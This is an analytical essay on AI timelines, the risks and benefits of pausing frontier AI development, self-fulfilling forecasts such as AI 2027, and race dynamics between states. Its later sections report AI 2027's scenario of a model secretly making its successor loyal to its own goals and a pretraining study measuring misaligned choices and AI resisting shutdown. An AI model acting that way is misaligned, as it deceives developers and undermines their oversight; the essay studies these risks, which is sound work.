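MacAskill and Taylor call several of their inputs "illegible guesses". They first expected later dates to be better, but changed their minds when they saw how much China's growing chances mattered. A slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have led them to rate 2027 highest. If Taylor's values for 2027 and 2035 were swapped, the gain from moving probability to 2035 would become a small loss, even though takeover would still be less likely in 2035.

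MacAskill and Taylor's estimates also don't isolate the effect of deliberately delaying AI. They estimate how good the world would be if AI research were automated in 2035, whatever the reason for that date. They expect a later transition to go better partly because late arrival would suggest that AI progress is difficult, so the final stages would probably be slower too. A government that delays AI by decree gains the extra years of science and preparation, but it does not make progress more difficult. A delay could also change who leads by more or less than the passage of time normally would. If an agreement brought the lower coup risk of 2035 but kept the 2027 odds of who leads, Taylor's figures would give an 86.5% chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power, compared with 80% for an ordinary 2035. If the US slowed down alone, China's chances of leading could rise faster than Taylor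 assumed.

### How a pause changes the risk

Planners can learn little from dates about the period that worries them most, when AI takes over AI research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models this period, often called takeoff. It runs from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task.

In the model, a company at full speed uses 50% of its compute for making AI models more capable, 5% for safety research and the rest for serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months whatever it does.

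Capability is an index from 0 to 1. It rises at a rate that depends on the square root of research compute and on the current model's skill at AI research, which improves tenfold over the period. Progress therefore starts slowly and ends very fast. At full speed, takeoff lasts 18 months, and capability rises from 0.5 to 1 in only the last three months.

Meanwhile, the company accumulates safety knowledge. Each month at the usual level of effort removes 8.3% of the danger at every later stage. The danger at any moment is:

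danger per month = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here S is the stock of safety knowledge, and a larger S reduces both kinds of danger. The first, h, is the danger of running a model at the current capability, which accumulates every month. The second, k, is the danger of each step up in capability, because nobody yet knows how the stronger model will behave. Halving the speed halves the danger from k each month but doubles the number of months, so the total from k is unchanged and the total from h doubles. Slowing down therefore lowers the overall risk only if the company learns enough about safety in the extra time.

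Adding up the danger over all months gives a total H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75% probability corresponds to an H of 1.386.

Suppose the company pauses for 12 months at the start, continues its usual safety research and then resumes the same path with the same compute. The added knowledge multiplies all later danger by 0.356, reducing it from 1.386 to 0.493. Waiting adds only 0.018, because the first model isn't very dangerous. The total of 0.511 corresponds to a 40% probability of catastrophe.

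Gan assumed both risk figures in the model, 75% without a pause and 40% with a year's pause, so they aren't evidence that a pause would reduce the risk by that much.

| Origin | Figures |
|---|---|
| Judgments from the AI Futures Project | 18 months at full speed; 75% risk at full speed; 40% with regulation; about a year for a rival to catch up |
| Gan's assumptions | compute doubles every six months; half the danger comes from operating models; three-quarters of it falls in the second half of the capability index; the 40% corresponds to a 12-month pause |
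| Fitted to match the above | 8.3% of later danger removed per month of safety research; the overall speed of progress; the overall level of danger |

The AI Futures Project offered its percentages "for the sake of example". Its 40% figure was for a system of outside risk assessors, which Gan chose to represent as a 12-month pause. Gan then solved for the rate of safety learning that would produce 40%.

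In the model, if safety research were half as productive as in the fitted case, the same pause would leave the risk at about 57%. If safety research achieved nothing, the risk would be slightly above 75%. In the formula for W(a), moving one point of probability from a full-speed takeoff to a paused one would be worth 0.35 points in the fitted case, 0.18 if research were half as productive, and slightly less than zero if it achieved nothing. These figures depend on how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured.

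The 75% is also disputed. Gan notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10%. A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), uses 25% as a lower case for a full-speed takeoff and scales the 40% down to 10%. Moving a point of probability to the safer path is then worth 0.15 points, less than half as much as before.

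That companion paper also compares a within-scenario effect with a scenario-shifting one. In its example, three companies race through takeoff in 18 months with a 75% risk of catastrophe. If a rule made them all spend 25% of their compute on safety but let them keep racing, the risk would fall to 53.6%. If they all adopted the pace that was best for them as a group, takeoff would last 69 months and the risk would be 4.1%. In September 2026, six companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, such an accord can make a race safer but doesn't slow it. The 4.1% figure assumes that nobody else is racing. A foreign rival that needed a year to catch up would overtake the three companies, because the slower pace adds more than four years to their takeoff.

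### When in takeoff to slow down

For a short pause, Gan gives the value of one more month as:

value = (safety knowledge gained in the month × danger still ahead) − danger of standing still for the month

At the start of takeoff, this value is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117 of H. It falls as the current model becomes more dangerous and less of the takeoff remains. With the usual safety effort, it turns negative after 15.9 months, because by then another month with a very capable and poorly understood model adds more danger than the month's research removes.

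The AI Futures Project would rather save most of the delay for late in takeoff, because it argues that haste is most dangerous then and that researchers would have much more capable AI to help them with safety. The two positions differ because Gan's main version assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout and that its results stay useful. If Gan lets research become three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge go out of date, the best moment for a 12-month pause moves from the start to about month nine. Even then, pausing at the start is only modestly worse, cutting the risk by 44.8 points instead of 47.9. Waiting too long is a bigger danger, because AI passes through the last half of the capability index in three months, and a government might still be debating when those months ended.

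### Reasons a delay could backfire

Delaying superintelligence prolongs humanity's exposure to other threats, most of which a safe superintelligence could end. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) weighs this against the benefit of more time for safety research. Its guess is that a year of such research lowers the risk from AI by about one percentage point. If so, delay is worthwhile unless it adds more than one percentage point of other risks per year.

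Familiar threats fall far short of that. The report uses an estimate from Ord's book *The Precipice*, which puts the risk of existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 per century, or about 0.001 percentage points a year. Engineered pandemics and other new technologies are a stronger reason for haste. Even with those included, MacAskill and Taylor's estimates for all catastrophes other than takeovers rise by only 1 to 1.5 percentage points between 2027 and 2035. On those figures, the added risk could outweigh a small fall in takeover risk but not a large one.

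Existing AI systems can also be dangerous during a pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, disaster remains possible until safety research has caught up with the most capable system, even if nobody builds a stronger one. If safety research is useless, some slowdowns are worse than no slowdown. Gan finds that minimum compute shares then raise the risk by 5.4 points, and a lag on the models used for research raises it by 16.8. The lag is worse because most of the time it adds comes late in takeoff, when models are most dangerous to operate.

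Another objection is that chips pile up during the restraint. If it then ends suddenly, companies can advance much faster than they could have before. The AI Futures Project calls the unused capacity "dry tinder". In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), the project's Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that a renewed race could start with ten or even a hundred times as much compute.

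In Gan's model, the extra chips help. Compute quadruples during a year's pause, so a company can then follow its original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety. If it spends the whole year on safety research and then splits its compute this way, the risk is 8% even when the productivity of safety research is only 69% of the fitted figure. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service.

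Even if safety research yields nothing and the company resumes with half its compute on capability, a pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points, because the company then spends less time at the most dangerous levels of capability. This assumes that the danger from a step in capability doesn't depend on how fast the company takes it. If hurried steps are more dangerous than slow ones, as people who worry about stored-up chips believe, a fast catch-up could cancel the gain. The extra chips therefore help if companies stay under control after the pause, but are dangerous if they return to racing.

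Governments most readily object that if the leaders stopped, the lead would pass to someone less careful. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind but would take a year to catch up, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and algorithms and would have less to copy. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes this effect in a model of two countries. For the model to match a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up, the follower has to get 81% of its initial progress from the leader, a figure that nobody has observed directly.

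In that model, if the follower keeps racing, a monthly risk cap and a lag on research models both make the leader's own systems safer but raise the risk to the world. They slow the leader most near the end of takeoff, which lets the follower catch up when AI is most dangerous. Minimum compute shares spread the delay more evenly. A planner who counted only the leader's risk would therefore wrongly conclude that two of the AI Futures Project's four rules make the world safer.

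But racing does not necessarily protect the lead. The AI Futures Project points out that American companies cannot yet keep determined foreign governments from stealing their models. If the US built superhuman AI quickly, China might soon have a copy. A slowdown that gave companies time to improve security could leave the US further ahead when it mattered. The value of all four rules also depends on whether China would slow down in return.

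*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) accepts that such trade-offs could make the slowdowns on offer not worth pursuing, but still favours working hard to make restraint possible. The ability to slow down has value before anyone decides to use it. A government that had already tested its inspection methods could impose a pause if safety research was going badly, or hold off if a rival was about to take the lead. That makes preparation easier to justify than an immediate slowdown, as long as preparing doesn't alarm rivals.

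### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents a detailed scenario called "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. The blog Planned Obsolescence describes the plan as, at its most basic, an arms control deal.

The two countries reach their agreement in 2029. AI progress continues under limits until 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts. The countries then pause progress for about five years and use large numbers of expert-level AI systems to work on safety. Kokotajlo gives the plan four principles: it buys time by banning the rapid feedback in which AI improves AI, requires companies to publish nearly everything about how they train their models, lets firms in many countries catch up with the leaders, and requires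 progress made under the deal to be reversible.

*AI 2040 Plan A* does not propose a permanent ban. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it holds that people can slow superintelligence but cannot prevent it. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* rejects an indefinite halt because it would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, and because the longer it lasted, the more likely someone would be to build superintelligence in secret.

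The plan addresses the problem of stored-up chips by making new construction reversible. If the deal breaks down, each side can destroy the data centres the other built after signing. The two sides might make this possible by installing remote switches, or by placing new data centres in third countries, where an attack would be less likely to start a world war.

An invented example shows why this matters so much to the plan's value. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 85% if a deal lasts, 45% if there is never a deal, and 35% if a deal collapses and leaves both sides racing with far more chips. Trying for a deal then lowers the chance of a good outcome if the deal is more than 80% likely to collapse. If destroying the new chips returned both sides to where they started, a collapse would leave the chance at 45%, and even a fragile deal would be worth attempting. In practice, they wouldn't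 fully return to that point, because nobody can unpublish the research.

Plan A puts the chance of something like its plan happening at 5–20%. Kokotajlo estimates a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it does happen, but thinks humans would more likely than not lose control of AI in a race. On those figures, each percentage point of probability moved from a race to Plan A adds at least 0.35 points to the chance of avoiding catastrophe. For someone who accepts the 15% estimate but puts the risk of catastrophe in a race at 25%, the gain is only 0.1 points. The 5–20% is the plan's overall chance, so a funder can't tell from it how much a grant for inspection technology, say, would raise that chance.

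The plan's five-year pause is also long compared with the agreements in Gan's model. As chips accumulate, a country that cheats can catch up with the paused frontier sooner, so the other side has less time to respond and must spend more on monitoring. In Gan's illustrative case, the time to respond falls from 12 months to under six after two years. The agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs for at least one side after 18.9 months. Verified safety research by both countries would extend that to 25.5 months, while halving the cost of monitoring instead would extend it to 31.8. Plan A's rule on destroying new data centres is meant to counter the growth in chips that shortens the response time. The rule would have to work for a long time, because the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely if researchers still haven't learned how to make superintelligence safe.

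## Checking whether a published forecast changes the outcome

A published forecast can change the odds of the outcome it predicts, because people act on what they expect to happen. A forecaster who announces a 50% chance of an AI race may frighten two governments into starting one, or into signing an agreement that prevents it. Forecasts differ in this way from treaties and compute limits, which change the odds by restricting what companies and governments can do.

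### Merton's bank run

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in a 1948 essay of that title. In his imaginary example, set in 1932, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is insolvent. Depositors who believe the rumour hurry to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once. Merton defined such a prophecy as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" that then makes the false belief true. Anyone who spread the rumour can afterwards point to the closed bank as proof that they were right.

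Merton's definition covers only beliefs that start out false. In the broader sense used here, a forecast is self-fulfilling if acting on it makes the predicted event more likely, even if the event was already fairly likely. A forecast is self-defeating if acting on it makes the event less likely. Merton had described an example in 1936. Marx predicted that wealth would become ever more concentrated and the masses ever poorer. Socialist preaching based on that prediction helped to spread trade unions, which slowed the trend.

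Forecasts of disaster are often self-defeating. Unfolding Atlas' *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* gives the examples of flood predictions, which lead people to build dikes, and dire climate projections, which have led governments to cut emissions. If climate scientists allow for the action their warnings will provoke, they have to publish milder forecasts, which may then provoke less action. Many other forecasts don't affect the outcome. For example, predicting when the Sun will swallow the Earth doesn't change how fast the Sun burns hydrogen.

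### Forecasts that stay correct after people react

Two papers from 1954 showed that a public forecast can often be correct even when people react to it. Herbert Simon considered election polls, which can draw voters towards the leading candidate or the underdog. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani considered economic forecasts, such as a predicted price that leads producers to change how much they supply. In both cases, a forecaster who knows how people will react can look for what mathematicians call a fixed point, a figure that is still right once people have reacted to it.

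Suppose that when a forecaster publishes a probability f of an AI race, the true probability becomes:

true chance = 0.2 + 0.6f

In this invented example of a self-fulfilling forecast, publishing a probability p makes the true chance 0.2 + 0.6p. If the forecaster publishes 30%, the true chance becomes 38%, so the forecast is too low. Publishing 38% instead raises the true chance to about 43%. If the forecaster keeps correcting the figure, it settles at 50%, where the forecast matches the true chance because 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5.

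A forecast that stays correct after publication always exists if the reaction is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a jump in the true chance. A forecast of 0% can't be too high and a forecast of 100% can't be too low, so the error must be zero at some point in that range. If readers react abruptly, a correct forecast may not exist. Suppose a government will ban large training runs if the published risk of an accident is above 30%, and the ban would cut the risk from 40% to 5%. No published forecast can then be correct, because any figure above 30% triggers the ban and lowers the risk to 5%, while any other figure leaves the risk at 40%.

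Readers' reactions also change the effect of everything else that influences a race. Suppose some outside event, such as a border clash, adds 5 points to the chance of a race whatever anyone publishes. The formula becomes 0.25 + 0.6f, and the self-consistent forecast rises from 50% to 62.5%. The clash adds 5 points directly. The updated forecast then alarms readers and adds 3 more, the next update adds 1.8, and so on:

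total change = push ÷ (1 − slope) = 5 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 12.5 points

The slope is the number that multiplies f. With readers like these, if forecasters kept publishing accurate updates, a direct push of 0.64 points would produce the 1.6-point break-even shift calculated earlier for the crash programme.

Now suppose the true chance is 0.7 − 0.4f, because higher forecasts lead governments to negotiate. The self-consistent forecast is again 50%, but the slope is now −0.4, so the readers' reaction offsets part of any push. The same 5-point push raises the self-consistent forecast by only 5 ÷ 1.4, or about 3.6 points. In both cases the forecaster publishes 50% and is right, so you can't tell from a record of accuracy whether the forecasts make races more or less likely.

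The bank run has more than one fixed point. The bank survives if depositors expect calm and leave their money alone, but they cause a panic if they expect one. The same can happen with an AI race if readers react weakly to low and high forecasts but strongly to those in between. Suppose the true chance is 20% for any forecast up to 40%, climbs steadily to 80% as the forecast goes from 40% to 60%, and stays at 80% for higher forecasts. Forecasts of 20%, 50% and 80% would then each match the true chance once published, but the 50% forecast is unstable. If the forecaster publishes 52%, the true chance becomes 56%, and publishing that makes it 68%, then 80%. Starting from 48%, the same process ends at 20%.

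This forecaster can't use accuracy to choose which figure to publish, and the choice may determine whether there is a race. Fudenberg and Koh's two firms are in a similar position when the level of danger is intermediate.

### Why the accurate forecast may not be the best one

Computer scientists meet the same problem when people respond to a model's predictions. Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt named it in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In one of their examples, a bank predicts that a borrower has a high risk of default and therefore charges more interest, which makes default more likely. They call a model performatively stable if it best fits the data that its own use produces, and performatively optimal if it has the smallest error of any model after people have reacted to it. Repeated retraining leads to a stable model if people's reactions are mild enough, but that model may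 not be optimal.

The self-fulfilling example above, 0.2 + 0.6f, shows how much they can differ. The table scores each forecast by its expected squared error, a common measure where lower is better. The last column uses the earlier invented example, where the chance of a good outcome is 40% with a race and 80% without one.

| Published chance of a race | True chance after readers react | Expected squared error | Overall chance of a good outcome |
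|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 | 72% |
| 30% | 38% | 0.242 | 65% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 60% |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 | 48% |

The only forecast that matches the true chance has the worst score, because an extreme forecast pushes the outcome closer to certainty and so makes it easier to predict. A forecaster paid according to this score would do equally well by forecasting 0% or 100%, although one leads to a much safer world than the other.

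Publishing 0% just to influence the outcome would be a lie, and it would work only until readers noticed and stopped believing the forecaster. It is more honest to publish conditional forecasts, as Unfolding Atlas recommends. A forecaster might give a 20% chance of a race if neither government speeds up its programme and an 80% chance if both do. Readers then learn how much the outcome depends on their actions, and the forecasts don't become wrong when people act on them. Conditional forecasts can also show that two people who seem to disagree about AI risk are assuming different amounts of regulation.

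Conditional forecasts can still influence the outcome. A government that reads "80% if both speed up" may decide that the other side is bound to speed up. Newspapers may print the higher number without its condition. The figures also have to reflect what speeding up would cause, not what it is evidence of.

### The case of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), the best-known AI forecast of recent years, raised this worry as soon as it appeared. It describes the next few years month by month. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates AI research in 2027 with a Chinese rival two months behind. The company then finds signs that its best model is working against it, and a committee has to decide whether to keep using the model. The forecast has two endings: humanity loses control if the committee continues, and keeps control if it slows down.

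The scenario's introduction says that its goal is "predictive accuracy" and that it is not a recommendation. A footnote adds that some people mix prediction and recommendation in the hope of a self-fulfilling prophecy, but that the writers are emphatically not doing so: "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass". This shows what they intended but not what effect they had, since people can cause an outcome without intending it, as Merton's depositors did when they ruined their bank.

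*AI 2027* reached a large audience. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, and team members spoke at Harvard and OpenAI. 80,000 Hours reports that video versions drew millions of views. US vice-president JD Vance probably read the forecast too. In May 2025 he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the paper of "the guy that you had on". He didn't name the paper, but Douthat had interviewed Kokotajlo about the forecast that same month (*An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, 2025). The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* says only that Vance "appeared to reference" it.

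It is much less clear what Vance took from it. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Critics of the scenario can see this as evidence that a powerful reader learned from it to fear losing a race. Its defenders can reply that the vice-president treated a pause as a serious question, and that officials in Washington had long seen new technology as a contest with China. Nobody knows what he would have said if he hadn't read it.

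In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, Saffron Huang, who works on the societal effects of AI, makes the main case against the scenario. She argues that its smooth story and emphasis on the team's forecasting record make the events look inevitable, and that it offers readers few places to intervene. A friend of hers in AI safety found the scenario discouraging. Huang compares a forecast's effect on events to venture capital, where excitement about a company attracts money that helps it win its market. The podcast's host draws a parallel with the early Cold War. Someone who assumes that a rival wants to escalate sees each of its moves as confirmation and responds in ways that cause escalation.

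According to Huang, Kokotajlo replied that the team didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and didn't expect to have that much influence. He also said that policy proposals would follow and would make more sense to people who understood where things were heading. Huang thinks Kokotajlo probably underrates his influence, and would have preferred the team to wait and publish the forecast and the proposals together. The proposals, Plan A, came out fifteen months later.

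The claim of little influence can be reconciled with Kokotajlo's remark to 80,000 Hours that part of the motivation was to "sort of wake up the world" if the two concern different readers. In the linear example, the effect of publishing is the slope times the gap between the published figure and what readers already believed. Kokotajlo says many people at the leading AI companies already expected something like *AI 2027*, so the gap for them was small and the scenario would have changed little even if they were quick to react. The gap was large for the public and for governments that had not thought much about superintelligence. The disagreement with Huang is therefore mostly about whether those readers can speed up a race, and whether they would want to.

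AI 2027 gives readers reasons both to race and to slow down. Its race ending is a strong argument against racing, and the text explicitly calls slowing down the better choice. But before the story divides, readers follow a long account of Chinese spying and a shrinking American lead. Only the choice at that point, not the race leading up to it, works as a conditional forecast. Kokotajlo told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the US can neither race flat out nor slow down alone while China takes the lead, a position that is hard to convey fully in a news summary.

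The dates have moved several times since publication, and people on both sides could be tempted to treat this as evidence. At the start, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading the story as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile, because several of the scenario's authors expected slower progress. The Irish Examiner reported that a later update put autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Three months after publishing a new forecasting model, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding had come forward again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The team's November 2026 update brought the dates closer still.

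None of this shows whether the forecast influenced events. A slower year could mean that the warning worked or that the forecast was wrong, and a faster year could mean that the forecast encouraged a race or that it was right. The reasons the team gave for its earlier dates include a new version of METR's measurements and results from newly tested models. A researcher could measure at least part of the effect by giving the scenario to a random half of a group of officials, then asking the whole group how likely they think a race is and whether they would support a slowdown. This would measure how the scenario changes officials' beliefs, but not how much those beliefs affect policy.

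### When the readers are AI models

A forecast can also influence AI without persuading any person. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, including a great deal of writing about AI. If most of that writing describes AI systems that deceive people and resist shutdown, a model told that it is an AI assistant might behave in the same way. *AI 2027* gives this as the reason science-fiction tropes keep appearing in the behaviour of real systems.

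Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (pieces of words). They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most writing about AI removed, including stories about hostile machines such as HAL 9000. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus millions of machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

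The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, based on a passage from *AI 2027*, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. For about two-thirds of the scenarios, the extra documents had described AI systems in similar situations. The rest had no matching documents, so they test whether any effect carries over to situations the documents didn't cover. The table gives the share of misaligned choices, those that go against what the developers intend.

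| What the model read | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| The same, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text with most AI writing removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that extra stories of misbehaviour do harm is fairly weak, since they added 6 points where they closely matched the test and nothing elsewhere. The 14- to 18-point drop after filtering is stronger evidence that existing writing about AI has an effect, though the filter removed neutral writing as well as alarming writing. Adding examples of good behaviour made by far the largest difference. In many of those documents, the AI considers doing the wrong thing and decides against it.

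Commercial models also go through post-training, in which developers teach them to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. Tice and colleagues post-trained their models and then tested them with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest. The ordinary model still made misaligned choices in 34% of the matched scenarios, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. The model trained on bad examples now did better than the ordinary one, possibly because early exposure makes bad behaviour easier to find and correct during post-training. But when the researchers added the bad examples only late in training, some of the increase in misaligned choices remained after post-training.

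The experiment measured small models' multiple-choice answers, which are very different from what an advanced AI agent might do over weeks of unsupervised work. The researchers had the budget for only one training run of each kind, so some of the smaller differences may be chance. The experiment also doesn't show that any single forecast matters. The added documents made up a hundredth of the 500 billion training tokens, while a single text of 50,000 tokens would make up a ten-millionth. Popular forecasts generate thousands of summaries, transcripts and arguments, which narrows the difference, but nobody has measured how many such texts it takes to affect a leading model.

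If a published forecast encourages governments to race, it raises the probability of the hard scenario. If it makes AI systems slightly less trustworthy, it instead lowers the chance of a good outcome within every scenario in which companies train on the forecast.

### Questions to ask before publishing

Most forecasters can't estimate a slope for the whole world, but they can go through their likely readers group by group. For each group, they need to ask how much the forecast would change the readers' beliefs, what those readers could do about it, and whether they would make the outcome more or less likely. In this invented example, the chance of a race is 30% before publication and the forecaster plans to announce 32%.

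| Readers | Belief before | Belief after | Change in the chance of a race per 10 points of belief | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI companies | 32% | 32% | +3 points | 0 |
| A rival government | 12% | 32% | +2 points | +4 points |
| Voters | 5% | 25% | −1 point | −2 points |

The chance of a race rises by 2 points, so the 32% forecast turns out to be correct. The companies are the most sensitive to the forecast, but they learn nothing new from it. The rival government is less sensitive but adds most of the danger, because it had hardly thought about a race before.

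With the earlier values of 40% and 80%, publishing the forecast still does more good than harm if the preparation it prompts raises the chance of a good outcome in a race by more than 2.5 points. The forecaster can also try to change what readers do. Voters in the table have only a small effect, perhaps because the forecast doesn't include a specific proposal for them to support. If it included a workable one that doubled their effect, they would roughly cancel out the rival government's reaction. This is the strongest reason for Huang's view that a forecast and its policy recommendations should appear together. However, waiting for the recommendations delays the forecast, which matters if the people who need the warning have only a year or two to act on it.

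Forecasters can test which way readers will react to a forecast, which is the hardest thing to guess without asking them. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Sessions like these could also include a few officials who have not followed the subject, and end by asking them what they would now advise their minister to do. If most of them say the country should build faster, the forecaster has learned that the draft may encourage faster AI development, which checking its accuracy would not have revealed.

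AI models also read forecasts, but forecasters who worry about influencing them don't need to leave out the danger. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding examples of AI behaving well helped far more than removing the alarming ones. A writer who describes an AI system secretly shaping its successor could also describe one that faces the same choice and reports the problem to its developers.

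## Judging whether preparing for a race makes rivals race

In the invented table of readers, a rival government became more likely to race as it came to expect a race. Whether a real government would react this way depends on what it thinks it could gain by racing, and on whether that gain changes with what the other side does. The same question applies to steps that attract more attention than a forecast, such as a crash programme or a large public investment in winning.

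### The security dilemma

A state that arms itself for safety can frighten its neighbours into arming too. They may all end up in more danger, although none meant to attack. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. In a 1978 article, the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed how states can cooperate despite it.

Suppose a government builds a large, closely guarded data centre to study dangerous AI systems before a rival builds them. The rival sees the same chips, guards and secrecy it would see if the government were seeking a decisive strategic advantage, so it may prepare for that possibility. AI makes such misreadings likely because the military and civilian uses of general-purpose systems are almost impossible to tell apart, as Katzke and Futerman note in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). Racing is also likely to promote secrecy, according to *Superintelligence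 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), and secrecy hides evidence that might have reassured the rival.

But rivals sometimes race for their own reasons. A government that wants the power AI could bring may race whether or not anyone else prepares, and in that case preparing doesn't make a race more likely. Two simple games show the difference between rivals who race because others prepare and rivals who would race anyway.

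### Two games

In each game, two states choose between racing and restraint. The numbers are what a state gains, and both states face the same payoffs. The prisoner's dilemma figures come from *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which uses them to represent the views of people who favour racing. The trust dilemma figures are invented.

| Game | A state's own choice | If the rival restrains | If the rival races |
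|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race | 4 | 2 |
| Trust dilemma | Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Trust dilemma | Race | 2 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state gets 1 more from racing than from restraining if its rival restrains, and 2 more if its rival races. Each state therefore races whatever it believes about the other, and both get 2 when they could have had 3 if both had restrained. The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives nuclear arms as the classic case. Suppose bombs cost 1 to build, and a country that gets them first can take 2 from the other. A country that builds alone gains 1 instead of 0. If the other country builds, a country that also builds loses 1 instead of 2.

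In the trust dilemma, each state prefers restraint if the other restrains, but would rather race than be the only one holding back. Its choice depends on q, the probability it gives to the rival's restraint:

value of restraint = 3q

value of racing = 2q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + q

Restraint is better when q is above 50%. Suppose each state starts with q at 60%, so restraint is worth 1.8 and racing 1.6. One state then makes a large public bet on racing, perhaps only as a precaution, and its rival's q falls to 40%. For the rival, restraint is now worth 1.2 and racing 1.4, so it races. The first state sees this and does better by racing too, so both end up with 1 instead of the 3 each would have had if both had shown restraint.

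The same announcement would change nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, because the rival would race anyway. A planner who is sure they are in a prisoner's dilemma can treat the odds of a race as fixed, at least when choosing what to announce.

A trust dilemma doesn't always make a public bet dangerous, either. The belief at which a state switches is:

threshold = loss from restraining alone ÷ (loss from restraining alone + gain from restraining together)

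The loss is how much worse restraint pays than racing when the rival races, and the gain is how much better it pays when the rival restrains. Both are 1 in the example, so the threshold is 50%. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the game with payoffs of 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 when both race and 0 for restraining alone. These payoffs give a threshold of 1 ÷ (1 + 8), or about 11%, so both states would still restrain if their belief that the other will restrain fell from 60% to 40%.

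A planner rarely knows exactly what a rival believes. Suppose the rival will race if its belief is below a threshold of 50%, and the planner thinks that belief is equally likely to be anywhere from 35% to 85%. The chance of a race is then 30%, as in the earlier example of the crash programme. An action that lowers the rival's belief by one point makes a race 2 points more likely. The crash programme's benefit disappeared when the chance of a race rose by 1.6 points, so the programme would do more harm than good if it lowered the rival's belief by more than 0.8 points. The same drop in belief would matter less if the planner's range were wider or nowhere near the threshold.

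### Which game fits AI

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. It measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that slows down for safety loses security if its rival keeps going. This result assumes that states care more about relative power than about shared danger, because a rival could dominate them soon while misaligned AI is a more distant threat. The formula has no term for disaster, so racing is bound to be the better choice. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also starts from a one-off prisoner's dilemma, between the US and China. The dominant outcome in that game is mutual sabotage, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

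People who want the US to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. To argue for the trust dilemma, Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and contend that they imply that racing is extremely dangerous.

If superintelligence could disable a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would have reason to attack data centres before the project succeeded. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small. Better security could stop the rival from stealing the system and erasing the leader's advantage, but it would also give the rival more reason to attack. A leap in capability sudden enough to be decisive would also leave researchers very little time to learn how to control the system. Even a state that kept control of the system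 might lose its democracy to the few people in charge of the project.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a state's choice depends on what it thinks its rival will do. The state thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. It would hold back if it put the rival's chance of building below 10%. Inspections could lower that estimate, and they wouldn't need to be perfect, because the estimate only has to fall below the state's threshold. Katzke and Futerman expect the huge data centres to be easy to spot, though they acknowledge that training spread over many sites, or more efficient algorithms, could change that.

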